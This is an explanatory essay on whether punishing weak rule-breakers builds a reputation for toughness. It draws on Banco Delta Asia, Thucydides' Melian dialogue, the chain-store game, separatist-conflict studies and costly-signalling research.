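# Punishing weak violators to build a reputation for toughness

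## What it means to make an example of a weak violator

Making an example of a weak violator means punishing a small offender to warn others who might break the same rule. In September 2005 the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a family-run bank in Macau, a "primary money laundering concern" over its North Korean business, and banks elsewhere began to drop North Korean customers. David Asher, who had helped plan the action at the State Department, told the US Congress in April 2007 that the bank was a symbolic target. He said the aim was "to kill the chicken to scare the monkeys", the monkeys being big Chinese banks.

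In this case, the United States was the sender, meaning the state or institution that threatens or imposes a punishment. Banco Delta Asia was the target, the state or firm that the sender punishes. The Chinese banks were observers, third parties that watch the punishment and may later decide whether to break the same rule. The terms "sender" and "target" come from research on economic sanctions. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) applies them to states: a sender threatens to disrupt trade, aid or finance unless the target meets a stated political demand. Exemplary punishment is punishment that a sender imposes chiefly to influence observers, whatever it does to the target, and it does not require a demand.

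The sender hopes to show observers its resolve, meaning its willingness to accept harm to itself in order to carry out a threat. Resolve differs from capability. Nobody doubted that Washington could shut a foreign bank out of the dollar system, but a large Chinese bank had to guess whether Washington would accept the financial and diplomatic damage of doing that to a bank that large. A sender's reputation for resolve is what observers believe about its resolve based on its past conduct.

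A weak target is one that the sender can punish with little harm to itself, because the target can hardly retaliate and supplies little that the sender needs. A major power is a state that the sender could not punish without doing itself great harm. Selective enforcement means punishing some violators of a rule and sparing others that did the same thing, whether or not the sender means to set an example.

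### Melos, Admiral Byng and the chicken

Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta, which Fordham University hosts in English, contains a full statement of the argument. In 416 BC Athens sent a fleet and about 3,100 Athenian and allied heavy infantry to Melos, a small island that Spartan colonists had settled and that had stayed out of the Athenian empire. The Melians offered to remain neutral. The Athenian envoys refused, saying that Melian hostility could do Athens little harm, but that Melian friendship would be "an argument to our subjects of our weakness".

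According to the envoys, the subjects of Athens believed that cities kept their independence because they were strong, and that Athens left them alone out of fear. Melos was weaker than other islands, so its independence was more embarrassing to a naval empire. A state that is lenient in such an easy case looks feeble, but it doesn't follow that it gains much by being harsh, since passing an easy test may make it look no stronger than before.

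The Melians objected that an attack would turn every neutral state into an enemy, since each would expect to be attacked in turn. The Athenians replied that they worried little about mainland states and more about other islanders and their own resentful subjects. Making an example of Melos also took more effort than the envoys had implied. The siege lasted into the winter, the Melians twice captured part of the Athenian lines, and Athens had to send reinforcements. After the surrender, the Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children as slaves and settled 500 colonists on the island. Thucydides ends the episode there and doesn't say what the subjects of Athens concluded. He also composed the speeches himself, so they are better evidence that Greeks of his time knew the argument than that it persuaded the Athenian assembly.

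Thucydides has the politician Cleon make a similar argument in an earlier debate over Mytilene, an allied city that had revolted. In the text at Hanover College, Cleon warns an assembly reconsidering the city's punishment that compassion will earn "no thanks for your weakness from your allies". Unlike Mytilene, which had broken an obligation to Athens, Melos had declined to take one on, so it counts as a violator only if refusing to submit is an offence.

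The best-known European wording of the idea is satirical. In Chapter XXIII of Voltaire's *Candide*, the hero watches the execution of an English admiral and learns that the English find it good from time to time "to kill one Admiral to encourage the others". A footnote in the Read Book Online text identifies the victim as Admiral Byng, whom a firing squad shot on 14 March 1757. Bystanders explain that he had not come close enough to a French admiral in battle, and Candide points out that the French admiral was just as far from him. Voltaire was mocking the practice, but its logic is stronger here than in the Athenian case in one respect. Britain had the same power over every other admiral as it had over Byng and could shoot another about as easily, so his fellow officers could infer directly from his fate what might happen to them.

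The Chinese idiom is 殺雞儆猴, which the Jyut Dictionary translates as killing the chicken to warn the monkey and glosses with Voltaire's phrase in French. Taipei Times (2016) tells the folk story behind it. A street performer's monkey would not do its tricks, so he bought a live chicken and killed it in front of the monkey the next time it misbehaved. From then on the monkey obeyed. The chicken had done nothing wrong. It also cost very little, while the monkey earned the performer his living, so killing the chicken may not show that he would kill the monkey too.

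Speakers of Chinese also use the idiom as an accusation. The University of Hong Kong's *killing a chicken to scare the monkeys 殺雞儆猴* cites the academic Benny Tai, who said in 2018 that the authorities were treating him as the chicken when they condemned his remarks on independence. Writers on Chinese foreign policy apply the phrase to Beijing's sanctions. *殺一利百*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Education, traces an older expression, "kill one to benefit a hundred", to the *Book of Zhou*, a Chinese dynastic history, where the person to kill is a deeply treacherous villain who corrupts public morals. The villain makes a good example because the offence is grave, whereas the chicken makes a good example because the punisher loses little by killing it.

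### Why small targets tempt users of sanctions

Economic sanctions hurt the sender as well as the target because they interrupt trade that benefits both. The side that needs the trade more loses more. If a small country sells most of its exports to a large one, a ban removes most of the small country's foreign income but only a small part of the large country's supply. Sanctions between two large economies hurt both, and the target can add to the sender's losses by retaliating. Even sanctions on weaker opponents add up. Drezner cites a count by American manufacturers that the United States imposed or threatened sanctions sixty times between 1992 and 1996, against thirty-five countries, and an estimate of nearly $20 billion a year in lost exports.

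At the 2007 hearing where Asher spoke, Victor Comras, who had run the State Department's sanctions programmes, explained that governments hesitated over Iran because oil already sold for more than $60 a barrel and a cut in Iranian supply could drive the price much higher. The UN Security Council's first asset freeze, in December 2006, covered only about ten Iranian entities and twelve individuals. Nobody depended on Banco Delta Asia as they did on Iranian oil. Asher told the press that the bank was "an easy target" because its failure would not bring down the financial system, and that it "had never been the main offender in Macao". Jones Day, the law firm that petitioned against the Treasury's rule for the bank's owner, collected these remarks. The firm had every interest in making the choice of bank look arbitrary, but Asher was an official who had helped to make that choice.

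*Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner, 1998) models this temptation using two quantities. The first is how much more the target would lose from a standoff than the sender. The second is how often the two sides expect to quarrel in future, which matters because a concession today can weaken a state's bargaining position in the next dispute. Senders that expect few conflicts threaten sanctions only when their own costs are minimal and the target would suffer significantly. Senders that expect many conflicts will sanction even at some cost to themselves, but their targets also expect more demands and so concede less. The later book sets out the predictions as follows.

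| | Few future conflicts likely | Many future conflicts likely |
|---|---|---|
| Target would lose far more than the sender | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| Target would lose only slightly more | No attempt at coercion | Minor concessions |

Drezner reports that statistical tests strongly support the model, which explains well why states with little at stake in a relationship pick targets they can hurt with little harm to themselves. In the model, concern for reputation makes a sender more willing to accept harm to itself, and the sender that holds out for an easy target is the one that cares least about its reputation. Picking such a target is therefore not proof that a sender is building a reputation. But the model covers only the reputation that sender and target have with each other, with no third party watching. It leaves out the sender that might expect no further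 trouble from a small state and still want to impress neighbouring states.

### Four reasons to punish the weak

Suppose a survey found that weak states suffer sanctions more often than strong states that behave the same way. At least four motives could produce that pattern.

The sender may punish the weak state to gain a reputation for resolve among observers. If so, it would have less reason to punish if nobody were watching.

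A government may punish weak violators and spare strong ones simply because the weak are easier to punish. It may object to every violation of a rule and act wherever it can do so easily, without trying to teach anyone a lesson. A shop might likewise sue small customers over unpaid debts but not its biggest customer.

Or the sender may expect to change the target's conduct. Drezner cites Albert Hirschman's 1945 argument that great powers could use economic pressure to extract concessions from weaker states. Dependence helps even when the target is not a weak state. In 1992 a new Israeli government agreed to freeze new settlements after the United States had withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees. Dependence does not guarantee success, since Iraq lost roughly half its pre-war national product to UN sanctions and still would not leave Kuwait. But a sender that wants results has reason to prefer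 targets that depend on it.

The remaining motive is domestic politics. Drezner summarises a large literature in which voters demand that their government "do something" about a foreign outrage, military force looks too expensive, and sanctions relieve the pressure whether or not they work. A weak target suits this purpose because few people at home lose money when it is sanctioned. Voters who watch the punishment are not observers in the sense used above, because they are not deciding whether to break the rule themselves.

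A punishment makes an example of its target only if the sender's motive is reputation. All four motives predict that weak violators will be punished more often, so a list of targets cannot show which motive was behind a punishment, but the way the sender handled the case might. A sender that punishes for reputation can be expected to publicise the case and time it for an audience. A sender that wants only to change the target's conduct can be expected to lift the penalty once the target complies, even when observers might take that for softness.

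The action against Banco Delta Asia shows that one decision can have several motives. The Treasury told the same hearing that it had acted to protect the US financial system from a bank with grossly inadequate controls, and it pointed to reforms that followed in Macau, including a new anti-money-laundering law. Those reasons concern changing conduct, but its testimony also welcomed the effect of "notifying financial institutions and jurisdictions globally" of a risk, which comes close to a warning. The clearest evidence of an aim to make an example of the bank is Asher's account, though Asher (2006) told a Senate subcommittee that he had left the State Department in mid-July 2005, two months before the Treasury acted. The petition strengthens its case by crediting the Treasury's witness, Daniel Glaser, with calling the action a "shot heard round the world" for bankers, but the transcript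 attributes those words to Asher.

### Two audiences, three views

An example may reach two different audiences. One is other weak states, or small firms, that resemble the target. If the sender punished the target easily, it can probably punish them easily too, so they can expect the same treatment without thinking the sender especially resolute. The Athenians had this audience in mind. The other audience is major powers. Punishing a major power would be far harder for the sender than punishing the weak target was, so a major power has to make a larger inference, from what the sender did when punishment was easy to what it would do when punishment was hard.

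Asher thought that the action against Banco Delta Asia had scared much larger banks into cooperating. North Korea had about $25 million frozen there, while the big Chinese banks, he said, were handling hundreds of millions in North Korean business. In *Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act* (2005), a letter sent one day after the Treasury's announcement, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority asked every bank under its supervision to consider what to do about any relationship with Banco Delta Asia. That is ordinary prudence towards a designated bank and does not prove that the banks feared for themselves. An opening statement at a hearing of the US House of Representatives (2013) credited the action with leading other banks in the region to shun North Korean business. Even if that is right, large banks differ from major powers because they depend on access to dollars and cannot retaliate as a state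 can.

Three views of cheap examples follow from all this, and they disagree about what observers learn.

According to the oldest view, a sender can deter others by punishing violators that are easy to punish. Observers seldom know how resolute a sender is, so they judge it by what it has done, and a sender that punishes every small offence gives them no reason to test it. Game theorists formalized the idea in the chain-store game, in which a firm fights small rivals to keep later ones out. Models of this kind distinguish tough senders, who punish even when they lose heavily by it, from soft senders, who punish only when they gain by it.

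On the opposing view, observers give little weight to a punishment that required little sacrifice from the sender. A soft sender would also punish a weak target if it lost nothing and gained something by doing so, so the punishment doesn't show whether the sender is tough or soft. Demonstrating resolve requires a costly signal, which is an act a soft sender wouldn't imitate because it would lose too much. Drezner quotes David Baldwin, a leading scholar of economic statecraft, as saying that a statesman who wants to demonstrate resolve may do well to avoid the less expensive ways of communicating it. On this view, punishing a weak violator may still frighten others who know they could be punished as easily, but a major power learns almost nothing from it about the sender's resolve.

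The remaining view is that making an example of a weak violator harms the state that does it. The Melians warned that neutrals would turn hostile out of fear. Another worry is that a major power that sees a sender punish only the weak may conclude that it is safe. Comras made a related complaint about the sanctions on Iran, which he thought so mild that they persuaded Tehran that key countries lacked the political will to go further, though he was speaking of light penalties for a strong offender rather than harsh ones for a weak one.

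## The argument that cheap examples build a reputation

### Schelling and threats that depend on one another

The modern version of the Athenian argument comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote on nuclear strategy during the Cold War. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he argued that a country's commitments are interdependent. The United States had to respond to a Soviet challenge in one place because otherwise Soviet leaders would not believe it would respond elsewhere. Few places were worth the risk of a serious war by themselves, but defending one could make threats to defend the rest more believable.

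If Schelling is right, a sender deciding whether to punish a violation should consider more than the harm the violation does. A small state may do almost no damage by breaking a rule, but leaving the violation unpunished gives other states reason to expect the same leniency.

Schelling's own examples involved sacrifice. He thought the United States had lost some thirty thousand soldiers in Korea to save face for itself and the United Nations, and that this had been worth it. A sender shows that it will accept heavy losses by fighting a war over a place it does not much need, but not by sanctioning a family-run bank. So the interdependence of threats isn't enough to show that punishing weak violators builds a reputation. The argument also needs a reason why observers would behave differently after watching a sender do something easy, and game theorists found one while studying shops.

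### The chain-store game

Reinhard Selten, a German economist, described the chain-store game in 1978. A chain has branches in twenty towns. In one town after another, a local businessman decides whether to open a rival shop. If he stays out, the chain earns 5 in that town and he earns 1 by investing his money elsewhere. If he enters and the chain shares the market with him, each earns 2. If the chain starts a price war instead, each earns 0.

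A price war therefore costs the chain 2, and keeping a rival out is worth 3. One price war pays for itself if it scares off a single later rival, so fighting early and often seems like common sense.

Selten showed that, by the logic of the game, the chain should never fight. In the twentieth town it has no later rivals to scare, so it will share the market, and the twentieth businessman, knowing this, will enter. Fighting the nineteenth businessman can't keep the twentieth out, so the chain will share with the nineteenth too, and he will also enter. The same reasoning runs back to the first town, so the chain shares the market twenty times and earns 40. If it had frightened off the first seventeen rivals and shared with the last three, it would have earned 91. Selten accepted that the reasoning was valid but said he would still fight if he were running the chain, which is why he called the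 result a paradox.

Making an example of the first violator deters nobody if everyone knows how many potential violators there are and that punishment hurts the sender more than it immediately helps.

Two papers in the same 1982 volume of the *Journal of Economic Theory*, one by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and the other by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, solved the problem by relaxing the assumption that the rivals know what kind of firm they face. In their models, the rivals think the firm is probably soft, but there is a small chance that it is tough and would fight in every town whatever happened later.

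To apply the Kreps and Wilson version to violations and punishments, suppose that ten states decide in turn whether to break a rule. A state that breaks the rule gains 0.5 if the sender does nothing and loses 0.5 if the sender punishes it, so each state complies if it thinks the chance of punishment is at least one half. The sender loses 1 each time it punishes and gains 2 for each state that complies. All ten states start out believing there is a 1 per cent chance that the sender is tough.

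A soft sender would not punish the last state, because there would be nobody left to impress. The last state therefore complies only if it believes that the sender is at least 50 per cent likely to be tough. A soft sender might punish the second-to-last state in order to pass for a tough one in the final round, so a 25 per cent chance of toughness is enough to make that state comply. This threshold halves with each additional state remaining, and with all ten remaining it is below 0.1 per cent. A belief of 1 per cent exceeds the threshold for each of the first four states, so they all comply.

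If one of the first three states broke the rule anyway, even a soft sender would be certain to punish it. A tough sender would have done the same, so observers would learn nothing about the sender's type and would continue to put the chance that it was tough at 1 per cent. They would still be deterred, because they would expect the sender to punish them too, to protect its reputation. But if the sender let the violator off, everyone would know at once that it was soft, and every remaining state would break the rule.

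Punishing a weak violator can preserve a reputation for toughness without raising anyone's opinion of the punisher, as long as failing to punish would ruin that opinion. This is the best answer to the complaint that punishing the weak proves nothing. The Athenian envoys needed the conquest of Melos to keep their subjects expecting Athens to act, not to impress them.

The effect weakens as the number of remaining states falls. In the example, the fifth state breaks the rule to see whether it will be punished. A soft sender punishes it with a probability of about 31 per cent, and if it does, observers raise their estimate of the probability that the sender is tough to about 3 per cent. After that, a soft sender may stop punishing at any point. An institution that expects new potential violators to keep appearing is in a better position than one that expects them to run out.

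### When a soft sender punishes

Let *c* be a soft sender's loss from punishing the target, and let *V* be the future value to the sender of deterring others. Ignoring any direct gain from stopping the target, a soft sender punishes when *c* < *V*.

Suppose again that ten later challengers are watching and that deterring each of them is worth 2, so that *V* = 20. Punishing a minor target reduces the sender's payoff by 1, for a net gain of 19, while punishing a major power reduces it by 50, for a net loss of 30. Reputation alone would justify punishing the major power only if more than twenty-five such challengers were watching.

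These figures assume that punishment deters all ten challengers and that leniency invites all ten to violate, but the case for punishing the minor target holds under much weaker assumptions. If the example had only a 10 per cent chance of deterring the ten, its expected value would be 2, which is still twice what the government loses by punishing. A government that doubts examples work can therefore still find it sensible to make one when it loses little by doing so.

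On these numbers, a major power has no reason to be afraid. Minor states can expect punishment even from a soft sender, because the sender would lose 1 by punishing them and protect something worth 20. The sender would lose 50 by punishing a major power, so a major power will conclude that only a tough sender would do it. Punishing a minor state does not show that the sender is tough, because a soft sender would do the same.

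The result for the major power depends on who else is watching. If two other major powers were thinking of breaking the rule, and deterring each of them was worth 30, *V* would rise to 80 and punishing the first one would be worthwhile. This case is closer to Schelling's Korea than to Banco Delta Asia, since the sender would accept a large loss to influence opponents of the same size.

At the other end of the scale, the sender loses so little by punishing that it doesn't need a gain in reputation to justify it. Even a soft sender will punish with nobody watching if stopping the target is worth more to it than what it loses by punishing. Reputation changes a soft sender's behaviour only when punishing would be a net loss by itself but brings future compliance worth more than that loss.

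### Do governments fight one separatist group to deter the next?

Civil wars over self-determination offer a test of the theory outside the grocery market. Many governments rule several ethnic groups that might demand autonomy or independence. The government is then the sender, the first group to make a demand is the target, and the other groups are observers. Walter (2006), in *Building Reputation*, used data on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002 to examine whether governments are less willing to give way when they expect more demands later.

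She scored each movement by the most the government ever granted it, on a four-step scale: nothing, reforms that did not involve territory, territorial autonomy, or independence. She used the number of ethnic groups in the country as a proxy for the number of future challengers. She also estimated the economic, strategic and psychological value of the land that minorities occupied, and their share of the population, to measure how much the government might have to give up in later disputes.

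Walter found that governments were less accommodating in countries with more ethnic groups. Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018) reproduced her main model, which covers 86 movements in 51 countries, in *SDM*, which introduces a new data set on self-determination movements. Each additional ethnic group lowered a government's willingness to accommodate by 0.10 on the model's underlying scale (standard error 0.05). In Walter's data, 41 per cent of the 51 movements that both studies cover won some concession. For a movement with that chance, her estimate implies that five more ethnic groups in the country would cut it to about 23 per cent. Two of the four measures of what was at stake later, the strategic value of the land and the groups' share of the population, also made concessions less likely. The economic and psychological measures had no clear effect.

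Walter also reported that governments that had refused one challenger were less likely to face a second or third. A companion article by Walter, using data on ethnic groups from 1940 to 2000, found that groups decide whether to challenge a government partly by what it has conceded before. Together these results describe both halves of the theory, that governments resist for the sake of reputation and that observers take note.

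They are only indirect evidence about cheap examples, because the punishment is often a war. Walter (2009), in *Reputation and Civil War*, argues that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to deter its other minorities from trying to secede, but those wars were expensive for the Indonesian government. Her main model also didn't show governments singling out the weak. It included four measures of the relative strength of government and challenger, such as the number of military personnel and how concentrated the group was, and none of them clearly affected how much the government conceded. The measures are crude, but a strong habit of fighting weak groups and accommodating strong ones might have shown up in them.

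Sambanis and his co-authors think Walter's main result comes from faulty data. They counted about 450 self-determination movements in the period she studied, compared with her 86, and found that her sources had over-represented violent movements and missed many in rich democracies. They also disputed how she had coded concessions. She recorded none for the Nagas and the Tripuris, although India gave both groups states of their own. Walter recorded no accommodation for 59 per cent of the 51 movements in both data sets. Sambanis and his co-authors put the figure at 4 per cent, or 16 per cent when counting only concessions that governments had very largely carried out.

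When they used their own codings in Walter's model wherever they could, the effect of an additional ethnic group shrank from −0.10 to −0.04, or to −0.01 under the strict definition, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. Leaving India out of Walter's original data halved the effect. They also ran a revised model on 101 randomly sampled movements between 1945 and 2012. In that model, governments with more ethnic groups were, if anything, more accommodating, and this reversal was statistically significant under the strict definition.

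This seriously weakens Walter's evidence, though some of the new codings are debatable too. The broad definition counts a 1977 agreement to create a federal Cyprus as a concession to the Turkish Cypriots, although nobody ever implemented it. A deeper problem is that both studies score a movement by the largest concession it ever received. Eritrea became independent after rebels had overthrown the Ethiopian government, but losing a war after decades of fighting doesn't show that a state is willing to compromise. Sambanis and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also tracking concessions year by year, and again found no support for Walter.

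They think the number of ethnic groups is a poor proxy for a government's calculation about reputation, which must also involve how strong the present challenger is and how strong later ones are likely to be. They did not conclude that governments ignore reputation. India shows the proxy's limits, since it treated separatists in Kashmir more harshly than those in Assam during the same decades, when the number of groups that might have been watching was the same. They also cite Milgrom and Roberts for the point that a firm's price war deters only rivals in similar markets, and infer that fighting a weak challenger is unlikely to deter a strong one. Their data do not test this inference, which comes from theory.

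Indonesia is also a disputed case. *Drifting between accommodation and repression* examines Jakarta's policy in Aceh and Papua after the country became a democracy. Jakarta alternated between repressing the separatists and trying to satisfy them, and the study finds that neither reputation nor a simple weighing of costs and benefits is enough to explain the changes.

The theory also predicts that groups that see a government concede to another group will think it soft and rise up themselves. Forsberg (2013), in *Do Ethnic Dominoes Fall?*, examined territorial concessions around the world between 1989 and 2004 and found no sign of this, either within the country that made the concession or across its borders.

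Bormann and Savun (2018), in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, tried to explain why the findings conflict. They started from four conditions Walter had set for her theory. The government must expect to deal with several challengers, the challengers and their demands must be similar, other groups must be able to see what the government does, and those groups must be unsure how resolute it is. They focused on similarity, arguing that a group considering rebellion will learn most from how the government treated another rebellion, and will act on the lesson only if it has a grievance of its own.

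They tested this on 723 ethnic groups in 120 states between 1946 and 2013. Groups were more likely to start a territorial civil war after another group won autonomy following an armed conflict. The effect was concentrated among groups that had neither autonomy nor a place in the central government. For them, the probability of starting such a war rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in the first year after the concession, and the increase almost disappeared within ten years. No such rise followed when a government granted autonomy without a fight, although that estimate was imprecise and the difference between the two kinds of concession was significant only on a lenient test.

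Bormann and Savun attribute Forsberg's result partly to the years she studied, because the effect of autonomy concessions appears mostly before 1990. They also point out that she did not separate aggrieved groups from satisfied ones. The distinction between violent and peaceful challengers cannot help explain her result, since she looked only at concessions to armed groups.

India fits their account. In the 1950s its government conceded to largely peaceful movements for states drawn along linguistic lines. More groups made similar demands, but they did not take up arms. From the late 1960s Indira Gandhi began to negotiate with extremists, and violent movements spread across the north-east. A Bodo rebel leader there said in 1989 that Delhi negotiated "only with those groups that show their force".

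The study also tests exemplary punishment more closely, in additional results on how the earlier wars had ended. If beating one rebel group teaches the others a lesson, fewer wars should follow a government victory. The estimates pointed that way but were too uncertain to count for much. Governments that won and then granted autonomy to the group they had beaten did face more rebellions. Where the rebels had won and gained autonomy, no new territorial war followed. There may have been very few such cases, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that observers care about why a government gave way. A defeated government may have had no choice but to concede, so its concession is less informative than a victorious government's about how it would treat a weaker group.

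### Conceding to the strong to deter the rest

Reputation models in the chain-store tradition usually assume that the sender can fight as often as it likes. Daniel Treisman, a political scientist, dropped this assumption in *Rational Appeasement* (2004). Money, troops and political support are limited, and a sender that uses them against one challenger has less left to threaten the next. Conceding to one challenger can therefore preserve the means to deter others.

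The earlier numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose the sender has 50 to spend, punishing the major power would take all of it, and ten minor states are waiting to see what happens. If the sender fights, it may convince everyone that it is extraordinarily resolute, but it will have nothing left to punish the minor states with. They can then break the rule safely, and the sender loses another 20. If it concedes to the major power instead, it can still punish all ten minor states, which takes 1 each, and they know it.

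Under those conditions the sender should fight the major power only if stopping it is worth more than 70. The threshold would be 30 in a simple reputation model where the sender has unlimited means and giving way to the major power would encourage all ten minor states to violate. Schelling's argument and Treisman's can therefore lead to opposite policies towards the same major power. Which argument applies depends on whether the sender is more likely to run short of credibility or of resources.

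At the start of the twentieth century, Britain had reason to worry about resources because it had possessions on every continent and a growing naval rival in Germany. In a 1901 treaty, it gave up its claim to a share in any canal the United States might build across Central America. Fighting the United States over the canal would have used ships and money that Britain wanted for Europe, so the concession was poor evidence that it would give way to Germany or to a small state.

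Treisman gives a reason other than cowardice for selective enforcement. Both a tough sender and a soft one might spare a major power to save resources for later, so observers should not treat leniency towards the strong as proof of softness, as they could if the sender had spared a state that was easy to punish. A sender can therefore keep its hold over minor states while openly sparing a major one, provided that the minor states understand the reason.

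The major power will understand it too. If the sender spared the major power because punishing it would have been too burdensome, it and other states of its size can expect to be spared as long as that remains true. The policy also rewards states for making themselves more burdensome to punish, for example by building up the means to retaliate or by becoming a supplier that the sender cannot easily replace.

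## The argument that observers discount cheap punishment

If a soft sender loses little by punishing a weak violator, it will punish one just as a tough sender would, so observers who understand this have no reason to take the punishment as a sign of toughness. The reasoning comes from economics. In 1973 Michael Spence explained how a degree could help a job applicant even if the course taught nothing useful. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but if less able people find studying harder, fewer of them will think a degree worth the trouble, so employers can treat having one as evidence of ability.

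### Sinking costs and tying hands

The political scientist James Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make their threats costly. They can sink costs, for example by spending money they cannot recover on mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by making a threat so publicly that voters would turn on them for abandoning it. Leaders incur sunk costs immediately, but they incur the second kind, which Fearon called audience costs, only if they fail to follow through.

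Punishing a weak target is almost by definition a poor way to signal by sinking costs, because the sender gives up so little. It might work better as a way of tying hands. A government that has publicly punished several small violators in the name of a rule may find it embarrassing to spare a large one, and the embarrassment would depend on the publicity rather than on the size of the first targets. But somebody at home or abroad would have to penalize the government for its inconsistency.

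In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) tested how people react to signals of different cost by telling 1,707 American adults that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Some read that the threat had cost X nothing, others that it had cost 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat. When X had sunk costs or tied its hands, a threat that cost 2 was no more credible than one that cost nothing, while a threat that cost 10 was much more credible. If people judge punishments in the same way, a punisher gains no credibility from a punishment that costs slightly more than the minimum.

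Quek found one exception, which he calls reducible costs. In this case X paid in advance but would get the money back if it carried out its threat, and even a payment of 2 made the threat more credible. Similarly, a state that buys weapons or evacuates a border region before a war reduces what it would still have to spend if it fought. Some cheap punishments may work the same way, since an agency that hires investigators and wins legal precedents while pursuing small firms can then pursue a large one for less. However, Quek's respondents were members of the public judging invented countries, and he removed everything from the scenario that might suggest what X was like.

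Real threats show a similar pattern. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) covers 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Targets complied fully with half of the threats that came with a mobilisation or a conspicuous military manoeuvre, and with only 12.5 per cent of the others. This is a raw comparison, and states may mobilise mainly in disputes they care about more. The same data give less support to tying hands. Threats by democracies succeeded 40 per cent of the time and threats by other states 42 per cent, although elected leaders are supposed to face higher audience costs. Quek also cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who studied a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs were crucial in any of them.

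### Chamberlain's cheap threats

Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's 2016 book *Cheap Threats* used costly-signal theory to explain why the United States, the most powerful country in the world, so often failed to coerce weak ones. According to Sechser's *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, she argued that Washington had made force too easy to use. It had replaced conscripts with volunteers and contractors, relied on precision air strikes and drones, shared the burden with allies and paid for its wars by borrowing. Threatening force that was so easy to use did not show that the United States cared much about the outcome, so targets held out.

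On her count, six of eleven American threats succeeded during the Cold War, when force was more expensive, and only two of eight succeeded afterwards. Sechser points out that with so few cases, a difference this large could easily arise by chance. He also disputes three of the Cold War successes. There is no evidence that a rumoured nuclear ultimatum of 1953 ever reached Chinese officials. In 1970 mechanical breakdowns and fierce Jordanian resistance, rather than the American fleet, stopped Syria's tanks. And the peace terms that North Vietnam signed after the bombing of Hanoi in 1972 were almost identical to terms it had accepted three months earlier. If these three cases are counted as failures, the Cold War success rate falls from 55 to 27 per cent, against 25 per cent afterwards.

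Sechser also objects to the theory itself, arguing that if force were cheap for the United States, no one would doubt that it would use it. Chamberlain replies that Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi expected the Americans to "drop a few bombs and go home". Sechser takes this as evidence that force was not cheap enough. Air strikes were cheap, but the long ground campaigns that might have defeated these leaders were not, and President Obama said publicly that he would send no ground troops to Libya. Sechser thinks that a country that takes such care to avoid casualties and expense shows that it is sensitive to both.

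Chamberlain's account therefore implies that observers learn nothing about the sender's resolve from a run of easy punishments. Sechser's implies that they may learn the sender acts only when it can do so easily, which is worse for its reputation. Neither account gives major powers a reason to fear the sender. However, Sechser's objection implies that states the sender really can punish easily should believe its threats.

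### How far one punishment should move a belief

We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much an observer should revise a belief after seeing new evidence. We compare how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false. The probabilities that follow are illustrative.

Suppose observers start out thinking there is a 0.30 chance that the sender is tough. A tough sender always punishes a weak violator, and a soft one does so with probability 0.9. After seeing the punishment, observers should put the chance that the sender is tough at

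0.30 × 1 / (0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.93 ≈ 0.32.

Observers learn almost nothing about whether a sender is tough from seeing it punish a weak violator. A soft sender would also punish weak violators if it lost less by punishing than it gained in reputation (*c* < *V*). If every soft sender did so, observers' beliefs would not change at all.

If the violator had been a large trading partner able to retaliate, a tough sender would still have punished it, but a soft one would have done so only one time in ten. Observers' belief that the sender is tough would then rise to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.07), or about 0.81. The sender would have to punish twenty-two weak violators to raise it as much, even if observers treated each punishment as independent evidence. They probably would not, because whatever makes the first punishment easy for a soft sender makes the rest easy too.

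Next, a major power breaks the same rule and the sender does nothing. Even a tough sender might hold back to save its resources, so suppose a tough sender spares a major power with probability 0.2 and a soft sender does so with probability 0.9. Observers' belief that the sender is tough falls from 0.32 to 0.10. Had the sender never punished the weak violator, it would have fallen from 0.30 to 0.09, so the earlier punishment did almost nothing to protect the sender's reputation.

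The same figures give the chance that the sender will punish the next major power to break the rule.

| What observers have seen | Belief that the sender is tough | Chance that it punishes the next major power |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.30 | 31% |
| It punished a weak violator | 0.32 | 33% |
| It punished a costly violator | 0.81 | 67% |
| It punished a weak violator, then spared a major power | 0.10 | 17% |
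| It spared a weak violator | 0 | 10% |

The last row shows the same asymmetry as Kreps and Wilson's model. In this example, tough senders never spare a weak violator, so a sender that spares one loses all 30 points of its reputation, while a sender that punishes one gains only 2. Punishing weak violators can therefore preserve a reputation but adds little to it. A sender that wants to impress major powers needs a harder target, which is why some American officials in 2001 thought Afghanistan was too weak a target.

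The result is sensitive to the assumption that soft senders punish small violations nine times in ten. If they punished only three in ten, because enforcement bored them or voters did not care, then punishing one would raise the belief that the sender is tough from 0.30 to 0.59. Even an easy punishment can be informative if soft senders usually would not bother with it.

### Power and interests in the case at hand

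This arithmetic assumes that observers judge a state by its past conduct. The political scientist Daryl Press argues that in a crisis they do not. For his 2001 doctoral thesis, *What causes credibility?*, he used American and British archives to study how officials judged Soviet threats over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. He compared two hypotheses. If reputation mattered, officials would have looked at whether Moscow had carried out earlier threats. Otherwise, they would have asked whether Moscow had the power to carry out the present threat and enough at stake to want to.

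The Soviets repeatedly made threats during those years and then backed down, yet Press found that Western officials took them more seriously as Soviet power grew. The same officials worried constantly about what backing down would do to their own reputation. In *The Credibility of Power*, Press drew a similar conclusion from German decisions in the 1930s, arguing that Germany's leaders did not judge Britain and France by whether they had kept earlier commitments.

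Vesna Danilovic reached a related view in *When the Stakes Are High* (2002), a study of deterrence among major powers. She argued that a threat's credibility depends much more on the threatening state's interests in the region than on its efforts to demonstrate resolve.

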